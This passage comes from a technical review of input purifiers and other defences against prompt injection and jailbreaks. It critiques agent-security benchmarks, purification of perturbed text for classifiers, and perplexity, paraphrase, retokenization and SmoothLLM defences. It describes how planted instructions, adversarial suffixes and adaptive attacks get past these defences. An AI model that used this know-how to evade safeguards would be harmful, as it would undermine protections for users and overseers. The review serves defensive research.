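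According to their summary, this lowered the ASR of an undefended GPT-4o from 73.58% to 9.25%. The first number appears to be a mistake, because in their detailed results 73.58% is the ASR of a GPT-4o defended with delimiters around untrusted text. The undefended figure is 67.50%, so the fall is still large.

The fault inflates a defence's gain in percentage points. Bhagwatkar and colleagues' purifier cut GPT-4o's ASR by 51 points on the original benchmark but by only 7 on the repaired one, so the first figure greatly overstates how many real attacks the purifier stops. The relative reductions are much closer, at 76% and 72%.

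With Llama 3.3 70B, however, the repair lowered the undefended ASR only from 62.6% to 52.9%, so forced tools cannot be the main cause of the attacks' success. Bhagwatkar and colleagues describe another fault that more likely explains it. The tools return fixed outputs whatever the agent enters, and the benchmark checks only whether the agent called the expected tools, in any order. Llama called every available tool at every step and so scored 100% utility without attacks. An agent that calls every tool will also call the attacker's, whether or not it has read a planted instruction.

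Bhagwatkar and colleagues also write that utility drops to zero whenever the agent calls an attacker's tool. Their results do not fit this rule, because Llama scores 96% for utility and 63% for ASR on the same attacked cases. Whatever the code does, utility on this benchmark is a poor measure of whether a purifier preserved the information the agent needed.

Some of the attacker's tools also have harmless uses. A purifier may reasonably leave a mention of such a tool in place, but the benchmark counts the resulting call as a successful attack. This makes a careful purifier look slightly worse than an aggressive one.

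### InjecAgent's missing utility score

InjecAgent measures only ASR, so a purifier that deleted every tool output would score zero, and the results would not show that the agent had lost the data it needed. Detectors also benefit from this, though to a lesser degree. The detector that Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested reduced GPT-4o's ASR on the enhanced attacks to zero, but on tau-bench the same kind of detector cut GPT-4o's task completion from 52% to 7%.

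The attacks have also become outdated for some targets but not others. Without any defence, the plain attacks succeed against GPT-4o 8.3% of the time and the enhanced ones only 3.8%, probably because newer models have learned to distrust emphatic instructions. Against Llama 3.3 70B, the figures are 69.3% and 93.0%. A purifier that stopped every enhanced attack would therefore lower the success rate by about 4 percentage points on GPT-4o and 93 on Llama.

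Some cases are also ambiguous. In one, the user asks for the latest email about a project, and the planted text is a request to give an emergency vehicle priority at certain junctions. Without more information about the user's job, a purifier has no good basis for classifying this as an attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues advise against using either InjecAgent or Agent Security Bench. This seems a little harsh for InjecAgent, because it is a quick way to check that a purifier recognises common injections, provided that the tester measures utility elsewhere.

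### Saturation

A suite is saturated when so many systems score near the best possible result that it can no longer rank them. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' comparison on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the target, six defences, counting variants, have an ASR below 1.5%. These defences work in very different ways. For instance, PromptArmor uses a language model to find and remove planted instructions, while CaMeL turns the user's request into a fixed program and restricts where data may flow.

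The defences' attack success rates differ by only a few cases. PromptArmor's 0.47% and the 0.95% and 1.27% of two versions of another defence, MELON, match three, six and eight successful attacks out of 629. Bhagwatkar and colleagues copied these figures from earlier publications because they could not fully reproduce them, so the figures probably come from the first version of AgentDojo. Their own purifier had a rate of zero on 949 cases. Three successes on an older and smaller set do not show that PromptArmor is a weaker defence than their purifier.

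The suite's security scores now do little to distinguish the six, but their utility under attack still ranges from 33% to 69%. This is one reason AgentDojo's faulty utility checks matter.

A benchmark can also saturate because the target model already resists its attacks. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *AutoDojo* that AgentDojo's stock attack succeeded against an undefended Claude Haiku 4.5 in 0.3% of cases, which would be one success in the 389 cases of the three environments they used. A defence tested on this model would score almost perfectly against that attack even if it did nothing. They suspect that developers have trained many newer models on the stock attack's wording, so they based their main comparison on older models.

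A stronger attack can reveal differences between defences that a saturated test hides. On GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard, a detector, and Progent, which restricts the agent's tools, both had a low ASR under the stock attack, and PIGuard looked as strong as Progent or even stronger. When Ma and colleagues let an attacker revise the planted text after seeing which attempts worked, PIGuard's ASR rose from 0.0% to 28.0%, whereas Progent's was 7.7%.

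Jailbreak datasets may have a similar problem. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* compared 18 defences and found that, on the available datasets, simple baselines often did about as well as elaborate defences against unfamiliar jailbreaks. Either the elaborate defences add little, or the datasets are too easy to show their benefit.

Debenedetti and colleagues wrote that AgentDojo was "not meant to be a static benchmark with fixed attacks", and they made it easy to add new ones. Geng and colleagues nevertheless list it as static, along with seven other injection suites. Both descriptions are fair, since the framework accepts any attack but most papers use the one that comes with it.

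### Newer suites from 2026

AgentDyn, Li and colleagues' own suite, addresses the shortage of legitimate instructions. It has 60 user tasks and 560 attacked cases in shopping, software development and daily life. Every task requires the agent to follow at least one helpful instruction it finds along the way, such as a request to log in before paying. Tasks take 7.1 steps on average, against 3.5 in AgentDojo. The attacker's text appears in places that outsiders can plausibly reach, such as an advertising banner.

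Defences that had done well on AgentDojo did badly here. A detector from ProtectAI cut GPT-4o's benign utility from 53% to zero because it could not distinguish helpful instructions from planted ones. CaMeL also had zero utility, since it fixes its plan before the agent has seen anything. Li and colleagues' comparison did not include a purifier that rewrites text, but one that removes anything resembling a command would presumably fail for the same reason as the detector.

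PIArena compares three purifiers, PromptArmor, DataFilter and PISanitizer, through one interface on question answering, summarisation and long documents. Its planted instructions fit the surrounding document, for example by adding a phishing link or falsely reporting that the user's subscription has expired. Geng and colleagues conclude that defences which work on one kind of task often fail on another. They also describe a case that may have no good solution. If the user asks a question and the attacker plants a false answer, the document may contain a false statement but no instruction for a purifier to remove.

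Suites differ on whether such a statement counts as an injection. *MetaPI* (Wang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule based on what the author of a text is entitled to decide. Under this rule, a job applicant who exaggerates their expertise in a CV is committing ordinary dishonesty, but a CV that tells the recruiter's agent to hire the applicant contains an injection. So does a CV with a false note that the personnel department has already approved the hire. A purifier that looks for commands would leave this note in because it contains none. MetaPI uses the rule to turn existing tests of usefulness, including AppWorld and Terminal-Bench, into injection suites, so the security tests can keep up as the usefulness tests change. None of the defences in its first experiments combined strong security with strong utility.

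*On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces NTBench, a benchmark that plants instructions that would leave the answer nearly right, for example by moving a workshop in an announcement from 10 to 11 o'clock. Most suites use attacker goals that plainly abandon the user's task. NTBench only adds text to a document, which avoids AgentDojo's overwriting fault, and it does not count errors that the model also made without an attack.

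Meta-SecAlign-70B is a model trained to resist injections. With three attempts per case, attacks with conventional goals succeeded against it in 3.2% of the language tasks. Attacks seeking a nearly right but incorrect answer succeeded in 36.7%, and those seeking an answer with a harmful addition in 18.4%. Gong and colleagues tested models, not purifiers, but a purifier that judges text by its relevance to the user's task could easily have the same weakness. The ranking of the seven models also differed between the incorrect-answer and harmful-addition attacks, although both sets came from the same tasks.

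## Purifying perturbed text in classification tasks

Early purifiers for text classification protected models much smaller than today's chatbots. Li, Song and Qiu (2022), in *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks*, defended BERT, a language model that can fill in missing words and that researchers often train to classify text. Their method makes several copies of an incoming text and, in each copy, masks random words or inserts extra masks. BERT fills the gaps, the classifier scores every repaired copy, and the average score decides the label. An adversarial word may survive in some copies, but random masking is likely to remove it from others.

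Li and colleagues tested the method with TextFooler, an attack that replaces important words with near-synonyms until the classifier makes a mistake. On IMDB film reviews, BERT's accuracy fell from 94.1% to 2.8% when the attack could choose among 50 substitutes per word. With purification, accuracy was 51.0% under the same attack and 93.0% on clean reviews. They ran the attack against the complete defended system, so the attack could keep trying substitutes until some got past the purifier. Some of the gain may come from retraining, though, because they also trained BERT on masked and perturbed text.

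*Adversarial Text Purification* (Moraffah, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2024) replaced the masking with a single request to GPT-3.5, which rewrote each attacked text before BERT classified it. On AG News, a set of news stories in four categories, BERT's accuracy under the 50-substitute attack was 81.3%, compared with 34.9% for the masking method. But the newer purifier had an easier test, because Moraffah and colleagues attacked BERT alone and purified the resulting texts afterwards, rather than attacking the purifier and classifier together. Their main prompt also gives GPT-3.5 the correct label, which a real purifier would not have, and asks for a sentence that the classifier will assign to that label.

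Accuracy was 78% without the instruction to aim for the correct label, and 52.7% with a plain request for a paraphrase that didn't mention labels. A correct label doesn't mean that the purifier restored the text. One story reported that US consumer prices had dropped as a sharp rise in energy costs reversed. In the purified version, prices fell because of a significant increase in energy costs. This gets the cause backwards, but the story is still business news, so the test counts it as a success.

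Other researchers clean the classifier's internal representation of the text instead of the words. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* describes DiffuseDef, which adds noise to that representation, removes it in several steps and averages the results. This method requires access to the model's internals, so it cannot protect a closed-source model.

### The instructions in LLAMOS

Lin and colleagues call their purifier LLAMOS, short for Large Language Model Sentinel. It is a language model with a two-part prompt and no extra training. The first part, the agent instruction, describes the format of the input and the classification task, and warns that some sentences may contain an attack. It then sets the goal: keep the meaning, leave natural sentences unchanged, and modify attacked ones so that the target classifies them correctly. The second part consists of six rules:

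1. Change as few characters as possible.
2. Correct clear spelling errors.
3. Remove redundant symbols.
4. Replace, delete, add or reorder words if necessary.
5. Improve the structure for readability.
6. Make sure the sentence is coherent and logical.

The rules conflict. A purifier that improves readability will also edit clumsy but unattacked reviews, when the goal is to leave those unchanged. LLAMOS also follows the rules inconsistently. One review in the test data contains the misspelling "alientation", and LLAMOS removed a sad face from the end of the attacked version but left the misspelling.

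LLAMOS tells the purifier what the task is and instructs it to aim for a correct classification. Unlike Moraffah and colleagues' main prompt, LLAMOS does not reveal the correct label, so the purifier has to predict it. LLAMOS may therefore work partly as a second classifier that rewrites the text to match its own prediction.

The follow-up message that finally made the purifier remove the sad face from the "highly enjoyable movie" review is an optional step that Lin and colleagues call in-context learning. They tried it on an attack that adds one or two stray characters to the end of a film review. With GPT-3.5 as the target, robust accuracy rose from 89.06% to 97.66%, which matches the model's accuracy on clean reviews without purification. Against a stronger version of the attack, it rose from 66.41% to 92.19%. However, someone had to recognise the attack and write the message, which would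 be false for a clean input. Lin and colleagues do not report how the message affects results on clean reviews or other attacks.

Instructions to leave text alone are hard to get right. In *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025), a purifier was supposed to fill in only the masked words, but under early versions of the prompt it also changed other words or refused to restore text it considered inappropriate. The final prompt needed explicit constraints and worked examples.

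### PromptAttack and the GLUE tasks

LLAMOS's test uses six tasks from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. In SST-2, the model decides whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative. In QQP, it decides whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in RTE whether one sentence follows from another. MNLI is like RTE but adds the options "neutral" and "contradiction". Its two versions are MNLI-m, which uses the same kinds of sources as the training data, and MNLI-mm, which uses different kinds.

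The attack is PromptAttack, which Xu, Kong and colleagues (2023) introduced in *An LLM can Fool Itself*. It asks the target model itself to rewrite an input so that the meaning stays the same but the label changes. There are nine kinds of perturbation, three at each level:

- **Characters:** typos, changed letters, and stray characters at the end.
- **Words:** synonyms, deletions, and added neutral words.
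- **Sentences:** a meaningless user handle, a paraphrase, and a change of syntax.

The ensemble version tries all nine perturbations on every input. If any of the results fool the target, it keeps the successful one most similar to the original. The few-shot version also shows the model five examples of each perturbation. Xu and colleagues discard rewrites that differ too much from the original, measured by the share of changed words and an automatic similarity score, and count them as failed attacks.

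Lin and colleagues report the following ASRs:

| Target | Task | Attack | No defence | LLAMOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | six-task average | ensemble | 42.25% | 13.22% |
| GPT-3.5 | six-task average | few-shot ensemble | 48.81% | 19.42% |
| GPT-3.5 | SST-2 | ensemble | 56.00% | 23.77% |
| GPT-3.5 | SST-2 | few-shot ensemble | 75.23% | 48.94% |
| Llama 2 7B | SST-2 | ensemble | 66.77% | 21.18% |
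| Llama 2 7B | SST-2 | few-shot ensemble | 48.39% | 37.82% |

Averaging the six tasks gives 42.54% and 13.97% for the ensemble and 48.34% and 19.35% for the few-shot version, slightly different from the printed averages.

These results are weak evidence about open-weight and closed models in general, because they cover only one model of each kind and SST-2 is the only task the two share. Even on that task, the comparison depends on the attack. LLAMOS lowered the ensemble's ASR by 46 points on Llama 2 and 32 on GPT-3.5, but it lowered the few-shot version's ASR by 11 points on Llama 2 and 26 on GPT-3.5. PromptAttack also has each target write the attacks against itself, so the two models faced different texts. Llama 2 did this badly when it had examples to follow. Xu and colleagues found that it copied the arrows between the examples into its answers, many of which their filter rejected. Open-weight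 models also differ from each other. Without a defence, the ensemble's average ASR was 50.82% on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 63.20% on the 13-billion-parameter one, a larger gap than between the smaller Llama and GPT-3.5.

Lin and colleagues name the two models in their experiments but do not specify which one purified the inputs in each test. If GPT-3.5 purified the inputs for Llama 2, the Llama 2 results partly reflect the capability of a stronger model.

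### A mismatch in the attack success rates

All 14 undefended ASRs that Lin and colleagues report for individual tasks match Xu and colleagues' to the second decimal place, so they seem to come from the earlier paper. Xu and colleagues used the March 2023 version of GPT-3.5, whereas Lin and colleagues used LLAMOS to protect the June version. Xu and colleagues also averaged their figures over four wordings of each task, and Lin and colleagues list only one. Wording can greatly affect the ASR. On MNLI-mm, the ensemble's ASR on the smaller Llama 2 ranged from 51% to 94% depending on how the prompt described the task.

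A more serious problem is that the two columns seem to measure different things. Of the nine perturbations, the meaningless handle did the most damage to the purified GPT-3.5 on SST-2, leaving a robust accuracy of 74.45%. The bare model's clean accuracy was 97.66%, and 1 − 74.45/97.66 = 23.77%, which is exactly the ASR reported for the whole ensemble. The same calculation, using each task's lowest robust accuracy, reproduces the reported ASR in nearly every other task.

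The defended figure therefore appears to be the ASR of the single most successful perturbation. The undefended figure counts an input as a success for the attacker if any of the nine perturbations works on it, which is far more demanding for the target. Xu and colleagues also published undefended results for each perturbation separately, so it is possible to compare like with like more closely:

| Task | No defence, any of nine | No defence, best single perturbation | LLAMOS, as reported |
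|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 56.00% | 22.36% | 23.77% |
| RTE | 34.30% | 11.07% | 8.91% |
| QQP | 37.03% | 12.50% | 16.11% |
| QNLI | 40.39% | 12.16% | 11.69% |
| MNLI-mm | 43.51% | 18.78% | 5.65% |
| MNLI-m | 44.00% | 17.84% | 17.66% |
| Average | 42.54% | 15.79% | 13.97% |

On this basis, the average reduction is about 2 points rather than 29. For the few-shot version, the average falls from 21.6% to 19.4%, and the SST-2 figure barely changes (48.87% without a defence and 48.94% with LLAMOS).

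LLAMOS may still be useful. Xu and colleagues' filter turned some attacks into automatic failures, so if Lin and colleagues left it out, their test of the purifier was harder. The examples of removed symbols and handles also show real repairs. But the 29-point reduction is not a sound estimate of the purifier's effect. If an attacker could try all nine perturbations on each input, the ASR with LLAMOS would be at least as high as reported, and probably much higher.

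The robust accuracies have the same fault. For GPT-3.5 on SST-2, Lin and colleagues compare 42.97% without a defence with 82.52% with LLAMOS, but the first figure is accuracy against the ensemble and the second is an average over nine separate attacks. They write that the lowest robust accuracy with Llama 2 is 86.96%, but the lowest in their table is 68.96% and even the highest is only 85.16%, so the text has probably transposed two digits. The table's undefended accuracies, 47.93% for the ordinary attack and 30.42% for the few-shot one, also seem to be swapped, since the reported ASRs imply about 31% and 48%.

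### The missing clean test

Lin and colleagues report clean accuracy only for the bare models. They give no figures for how often LLAMOS leaves natural sentences unchanged, or for how the target performs on clean inputs after purification.

On MNLI-mm, GPT-3.5 answered 66.41% of clean inputs correctly without the purifier, but 67.44% of attacked inputs with it, averaged over the nine perturbations. With the purifier, it answered 74.22% correctly when the attack added stray characters. The clean accuracies all correspond to whole numbers out of 128, which suggests 128 inputs per task. If so, GPT-3.5 with the purifier got ten more answers right under this attack than it did on clean text without the purifier.

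An attack should not make a task easier, so the purifier was probably helping with the task itself, perhaps by rewording sentences to make the relationship between them clearer. The low ASR on MNLI-mm may be due more to this help than to removing perturbations. Running the purifier on clean text would separate the two effects.

### Five rounds of attack and defence

Lin and colleagues also set an attacking model against LLAMOS. The attacker knew the correct label and could change up to two letters in each purified sentence. LLAMOS then purified the result, and the attacker tried again. They measured the target's accuracy after each step:

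| Round | After purification | After the next attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.09% | 56.25% |
| 2 | 84.38% | 43.53% |
| 3 | 83.59% | 45.93% |
| 4 | 91.41% | 50.34% |
| 5 | 90.63% | 28.13% |

Purification does not make a sentence harder to attack later. The final 28.13% is the accuracy on a last set of attacks that LLAMOS had not yet cleaned, so it does not measure a defended system. In normal use the purifier acts last, so the column after purification is the relevant one. An attacker could alter the purified text only by tampering with it between the purifier and the target.

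The contest is also a weak test of the defence, because the attacker was trying to fool the target, not to find edits that survive purification. After a few rounds, both models started repeating themselves. For example, one critic wrote that viewers need not know music to "appreciate" a film's blend of tragedy and romance. The attacker changed the word to "depreciate", LLAMOS changed it back, and the attacker made the same change again.

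### Edits that change the meaning

LLAMOS could reverse "depreciate" because hardly anyone would write that sentence deliberately. It failed to remove the inserted "not", which is harder to reverse because an honest critic could easily have written the resulting sentence.

No purifier can avoid this problem by analysing the text more closely. Suppose an attacker turns a favourable review into the text x′, and an honest critic independently writes the same x′. The purifier g has only x′ as input, so it returns the same g(x′) in both cases, although the correct labels are opposite. If q is the share of such texts that come from attackers, reversing x′ is right with probability q, so it makes sense only if q is above one half. For "depreciate" that may well be true, but for an ordinary negative sentence it almost certainly isn't, unless attacks are extremely common.

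A purifier that deleted every "not" from a negative review would do well on a test made up only of attacked inputs, but it would ruin reviews that hadn't been attacked. *ExplainableGuard* includes an ambiguous example in which a reviewer praises a film, complains about the ending and concludes, "except for that, I hate the movie." The purifier changed "hate" to "love". The test counts this as a success, but the purifier could only infer the original word from the context.

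How often attacks change the meaning depends heavily on the attack and on who judges it:

- In *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack* (2025), people judged that only 7% of the attacked texts kept their meaning. Another 63% changed it and 30% were nonsense.
- *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) reports that 11% kept their meaning, far fewer than automatic similarity scores had suggested.
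- In *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024), the original label still fitted 59% of one attack's texts and 50% of another's. An ordinary paraphraser always preserved the label but fooled the classifier much less often.
- *TF-Attack* (2024) is more reassuring: people labelled 87% of attacked IMDB reviews correctly, compared with 93% of the originals.

None of these figures is for PromptAttack. Its filter allows character-level and word-level attacks to change up to 15% of the words, so adding a single "not" to a review of seven or more words would pass that check. Any such edits would keep the ASR above zero even for a target that reads every review correctly, because the test counts a correct reading of the altered review as a wrong answer. Some of the successful attacks on LLAMOS may be of this kind, and a purifier could only reach an ASR near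 zero on such texts by guessing what the writer had meant.

### Later purifiers and newer targets

*ExplainableGuard* repeats much of LLAMOS's test, with GPT-3.5 as the target and DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model that reasons in steps, as the purifier. With this defence, ASR on SST-2 was 40.89% under the ensemble attack and 48.61% under the few-shot version. On RTE, it was 13.18% and 10.32%. *ExplainableGuard* acknowledges that LLAMOS did better on SST-2, but the comparison may favour LLAMOS, whose figures seem to cover only one perturbation at a time. On whole IMDB reviews, which are much longer, ASR fell only from 38.71% to 30.11%.

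ExplainableGuard also compares purified texts with the originals using BLEU, which measures shared words and phrases and equals 1 when the texts are identical. Average BLEU against the ensemble was 0.82 on SST-2 and 0.62 on IMDB. These averages cover only the successful defences, so they exclude the cases where the purifier was most likely to have damaged the text. ExplainableGuard does not include a test on clean inputs.

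In *CluCERT*, Wang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report clean accuracy for each defence. Their method keeps the most informative words of an input, makes many copies with different synonyms, discards the copies that differ most in meaning, and takes a majority vote of the target's answers to the rest. With Vicuna as the target, clean accuracy on SST-2 was 91.0%, and two attacks that perturb characters and words had ASRs of 41.3% and 31.2%. An older method that fills masked words without checking the results had a clean accuracy of 90.4% and ASRs of 44.6% and 35.7%. There are no figures for Vicuna without a defence, so it is unclear how much either method changed clean accuracy or ASR.

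CluCERT also calculates how many words an attacker can replace without changing the answer. For GPT-3.5 on SST-2, the average is 1.58, counted over the words the method keeps. Taken literally, this guarantee covers every replacement, including "dull" for "charming". A classifier that keeps its answer after this change is robust by definition, even though it has misclassified the edited review.

PromptAttack is largely ineffective against newer targets. Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, ran its few-shot ensemble without the filters on GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B as the models tried to detect spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news. The attack succeeded in at most 1.15% of cases, so a purifier would have almost nothing to repair on these tasks. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (2025) reports that models often write out a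 clean version of a garbled question before answering it, especially when the noise is visible. This may help explain the low success rates, since the models would already be doing some of the purifier's work.

Perturbed text is still a threat, though. Sultana and colleagues' own attack uses one model to explain the target's answer and another to rewrite the text accordingly, for up to eight rounds. It fooled GPT-4o in 47% to 97% of cases, depending on the task. A language model also checked that each rewrite stayed close to the original, but such checks can fail. In a simpler version of the attack, Llama 3 gave high similarity scores to spam messages that kept only fragments of the original.

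## Rewriting, retokenizing and perturbing jailbreak prompts

A purifier that repairs film reviews has to guess which words an attacker changed, but GCG adds its gibberish as a separate suffix after the request. In 2023, Jain and colleagues tested three simple defences against such suffixes: a perplexity filter, paraphrasing and retokenization. They optimised the suffixes on two small chat models, Vicuna and Guanaco, attached them to harmful requests from AdvBench, and tried them on these two and several other open-weight models.

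### The perplexity filter

The perplexity filter is a detector, but papers on jailbreak purifiers routinely use it as a comparator. For a prompt of n tokens x₁ … xₙ, it computes the log perplexity:

log perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to each token, given the tokens before it. The filter blocks the prompt if the result exceeds a threshold. Jain and colleagues set the threshold at the highest value among the plain AdvBench requests, so the filter lets all of those through and reacts only to the suffix. A windowed version checks each stretch of ten tokens separately, so that the fluent text in a long prompt doesn't mask a short burst of gibberish.

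Across five models, at most 1% of the attacked prompts passed the basic filter and none passed the windowed one. The windowed filter wrongly flagged about 9% of AlpacaEval prompts on average, ranging from 2.5% with ChatGLM's probabilities to 16% with Guanaco's.

How often a perplexity filter rejects harmless prompts also depends on the kind of text. In *SecurityLingua*, Li, Ahn and colleagues (2025) put such a filter in front of GPT-4, and it rejected 18.6% of school mathematics problems but only 3.4% of graduate-level science questions. An average rejection rate over general instructions can therefore hide a much higher rate for one group of users.

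Jain and colleagues also optimised suffixes for low perplexity. Nearly all of these passed the basic filter, but making them both fluent and effective was difficult. The best compromise was to use suffixes of ten tokens instead of twenty, which had an average ASR of 52% without the filter. About a third of these passed the windowed filter.

### Paraphrasing

For the paraphrasing defence, Jain and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 to reword each prompt in at most 100 tokens and gave the target only the reworded version. They expected the paraphraser to keep the meaning of the request but fail to reproduce the adversarial suffix accurately enough for the attack to work.

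| Target | Attacked, no defence | Attacked, paraphrased | Plain request, no defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 5% | 5% |
| Guanaco | 96% | 33% | 31% |
| Alpaca | 96% | 88% | 95% |

After paraphrasing, the ASR was low on Vicuna, higher on Guanaco and highest on Alpaca. Guanaco complied with 31% of harmful requests even without an attack, so paraphrasing removed nearly all of the suffix's effect there, as it did on Vicuna. Alpaca complied with 95% of plain requests, so the suffix had added almost nothing for paraphrasing to remove. Purification can therefore restore only the refusals that a model has already learned.

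Alpaca's attack success rate fell seven points below its no-attack baseline. Jain and colleagues explain that GPT-3.5, the paraphraser, sometimes recognised a request as harmful and returned an apology instead of a paraphrase. A test with a paraphraser that refuses less often would probably not show this benefit.

Teaching the target model itself to refuse requires training, and a small amount of training had little effect. When Jain and colleagues trained Alpaca for another 500 steps with refusals mixed into the data, its compliance with plain harmful requests fell from 95% to 89%. It still complied with 95% of requests when the adversarial suffix was attached.

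Paraphrasing lowered performance on AlpacaEval by about 10% for Vicuna and Alpaca and 15% for Guanaco, partly because GPT-3.5 occasionally answered an instruction instead of rewording it, and Vicuna then thanked the user for the information. The 100-token limit presumably also cut detail from long instructions. Jain and colleagues suspect that the loss would be greater for prompts that teach the model a task through examples. An attacker with white-box access could also attack the paraphraser.

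### Retokenization

Retokenization changes how a prompt is split into tokens without changing its text. Many models use byte-pair encoding (BPE), which starts from small pieces of text and merges neighbouring ones according to a fixed list. BPE-dropout randomly skips some of these merges, so "studying" may reach the model as "study" and "ing". GCG chooses its suffix token by token, and Jain and colleagues reasoned that splitting the suffix differently might break the combination of tokens that GCG had found. The defender needs control over the tokenizer, which the interface to a closed model does not normally provide.

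They tried several dropout rates and found that skipping 40% of merges worked best for Vicuna and Guanaco:

| Target | Attacked, normal tokens | Attacked, 40% dropout | Plain request, normal tokens | Plain request, 40% dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 79% | 52% | 6% | 11% |
| Guanaco | 95% | 52% | 31% | 33% |
| Falcon | 70% | 78% | 78% | 73% |

BPE-dropout is a much weaker defence than paraphrasing. On Vicuna, the adversarial suffix raised the compliance rate by 73 points with normal tokenization and by 41 points with dropout. With dropout, Vicuna and Guanaco also complied slightly more often with harmful requests that had no suffix. Jain and colleagues suggest that the models had learned to refuse harmful requests only in their usual tokenization. Training with BPE-dropout might fix this.

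Falcon, by contrast, complied with 78% of plain requests but only 70% of attacked ones, so the suffix was making it slightly less compliant. Breaking such a suffix cannot improve safety, and the rise to 78% after it was broken may only mean that Falcon could process the request again.

On AlpacaEval, retokenization lowered Vicuna's win rate from 54.4% to 47.6% and Guanaco's from 53.2% to 48.9%. At a dropout rate of 80%, Vicuna's reply to one attacked request was that it did not understand the question. Jain and colleagues also tried an attack suffix of separate characters, which leaves retokenization few merges to skip, but it worked no better against the defence than the original suffix.

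### Random noise and a vote

Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothLLM*, took advantage of the same fragility by changing characters at random. Their defence has four steps:

1. Make N copies of the prompt and change q% of the characters in each.
2. Have the target answer every copy.
3. Have a judge decide whether each answer is a successful jailbreak.
4. Take a majority vote, and return a random answer from the winning side.

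SmoothLLM changes a prompt through swaps (replacing scattered characters), insertions, or a patch (replacing one continuous block). It applies these changes to the whole prompt because the location of any adversarial suffix is unknown.

Without a defence, GCG had an attack success rate of 98% on Vicuna and 52% on Llama 2. Robey and colleagues reduced these rates to 13.9% and 3.1% with only two copies of the prompt and 10% of characters swapped, and to below 1% with more than six copies.

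SmoothLLM is more than an input purifier because it also uses a judge to assess the model's responses. *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models* discusses it among defences that assess a request through the responses it produces. Robey and colleagues define both the vote and the ASR using the same judge function. If their experiments also used one judge for both, any harmful answer it missed would have passed the defence and not been counted in the ASR.

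For GCG, this judge searched for refusal phrases. When the noise made a prompt unreadable, Llama 2 sometimes replied that the text was a series of unrelated words, and the judge counted the reply as a jailbreak because it contained no refusal phrase. With few copies, heavier noise could therefore raise the measured attack success rate.

A better judge can improve the defence as well as the measurement. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM performed better with Llama Guard, a model trained to classify unsafe content, than with a phrase search. This combination requires a second model and about ten passes for each prompt.

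The settings also affect the reported results. Robey and colleagues tried many combinations of N and q and plotted the best result for each target. They report that SmoothLLM cut the ASR of PAIR, a jailbreak written in ordinary language, by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5. In their comparison with settings fixed at ten copies and 5% noise, the ASR fell from 76% to 12%, a factor of about six. The fixed-settings result is more useful because a defender has to choose the settings before knowing the attack.

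Noise also lowers accuracy on harmless prompts. With the same ten copies and 5% of characters swapped, Llama 2's accuracy on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, fell from 76.7% to 62.1%. With patches, it fell only to 67.0%.

Robey and colleagues propose a remedy that should not work as they describe it. If the vote result is "no jailbreak", the target answers the original, unaltered prompt. But the result is also "no jailbreak" when noise stops a GCG suffix from working, so the target then receives the original prompt with its suffix intact. The ASR should therefore be close to the undefended 58% on Vicuna, yet they report 0%. Their code presumably differs from the description.

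### The guarantee and its assumptions

SmoothLLM comes with a formula for the probability that it will stop a given attack. Robey and colleagues call a suffix k-unstable if the jailbreak works with fewer than k changed characters and always fails with k or more. Let m be the length of the prompt in characters, m_S the length of the suffix, and M the number of characters that SmoothLLM changes in each copy. The number X of changes that land in the suffix then follows the hypergeometric distribution:

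P(X = i) = C(m_S, i) × C(m − m_S, M − i) ÷ C(m, M)

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Robey and colleagues print M instead of m_S in the first factor, which must be a mistake because the probabilities would then not generally add up to one. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (Kumarappan and Mehrotra, 2025) gives the same version as above.

If α is the chance that one noisy copy fails to jailbreak the target, then α = P(X ≥ k), ignoring the small chance that a random replacement matches the original character. The chance that the vote stops the attack is:

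Defence success probability = Σ C(N, t) × αᵗ × (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over all t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

For example, if SmoothLLM changes 24 characters in a 240-character prompt that includes a 100-character suffix, 10 of the changes land in the suffix on average. If changing 6 suffix characters is enough to break the attack (k = 6), the probability α that the attack fails on any one copy is about 97.8%. With ten copies, the majority vote almost always blocks the attack.

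The formula applies to a suffix with a known k, so it does not guarantee protection against an attacker who finds one that tolerates more changes. It also ignores any effect of the noise on the harmful request itself.

Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested whether real suffixes have such a threshold. On Llama 2 the ASR of GCG declined gradually as they changed more characters. For swaps, they fitted this curve:

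ASR(k) ≈ 0.292 × e^(−0.376k) + 0.013

The curve is at 4.4% for six changes and levels off at 1.3%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra call the original assumption too conservative, but it overstates the defence's safety because it treats this remaining risk as zero.

They replace it with a weaker assumption, that a suffix with at least k changes still works with probability at most ε. This gives a lower bound on α:

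α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(X ≥ k)

The bound is about 93% for the prompt above, with k = 6 and ε = 5%. Kumarappan and Mehrotra suggest ten copies for a 95% guarantee, although by their formula two copies give more than 99%.

The weak point is how SmoothLLM's ε is estimated. The formula uses the chance that a particular suffix survives the noise, but the curve gives an average over many suffixes. Suppose that 5% of suffixes survive any amount of noise and the other 95% never survive. The average is 5%, just as it would be if every suffix survived 5% of the time. But attacks using the first group would succeed however many copies SmoothLLM made, so the protection could never exceed 95% on average. A sound estimate would require testing each suffix repeatedly.

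Kumarappan and Mehrotra tested only models with 7 billion parameters and assumed that the attacker does not adapt the suffix to the noise. They found that PAIR tolerates more changes than GCG. The formula also fits PAIR poorly, because a jailbreak in ordinary prose may have no separate suffix in which to count characters and changes.

### Compressing the prompt to its intent

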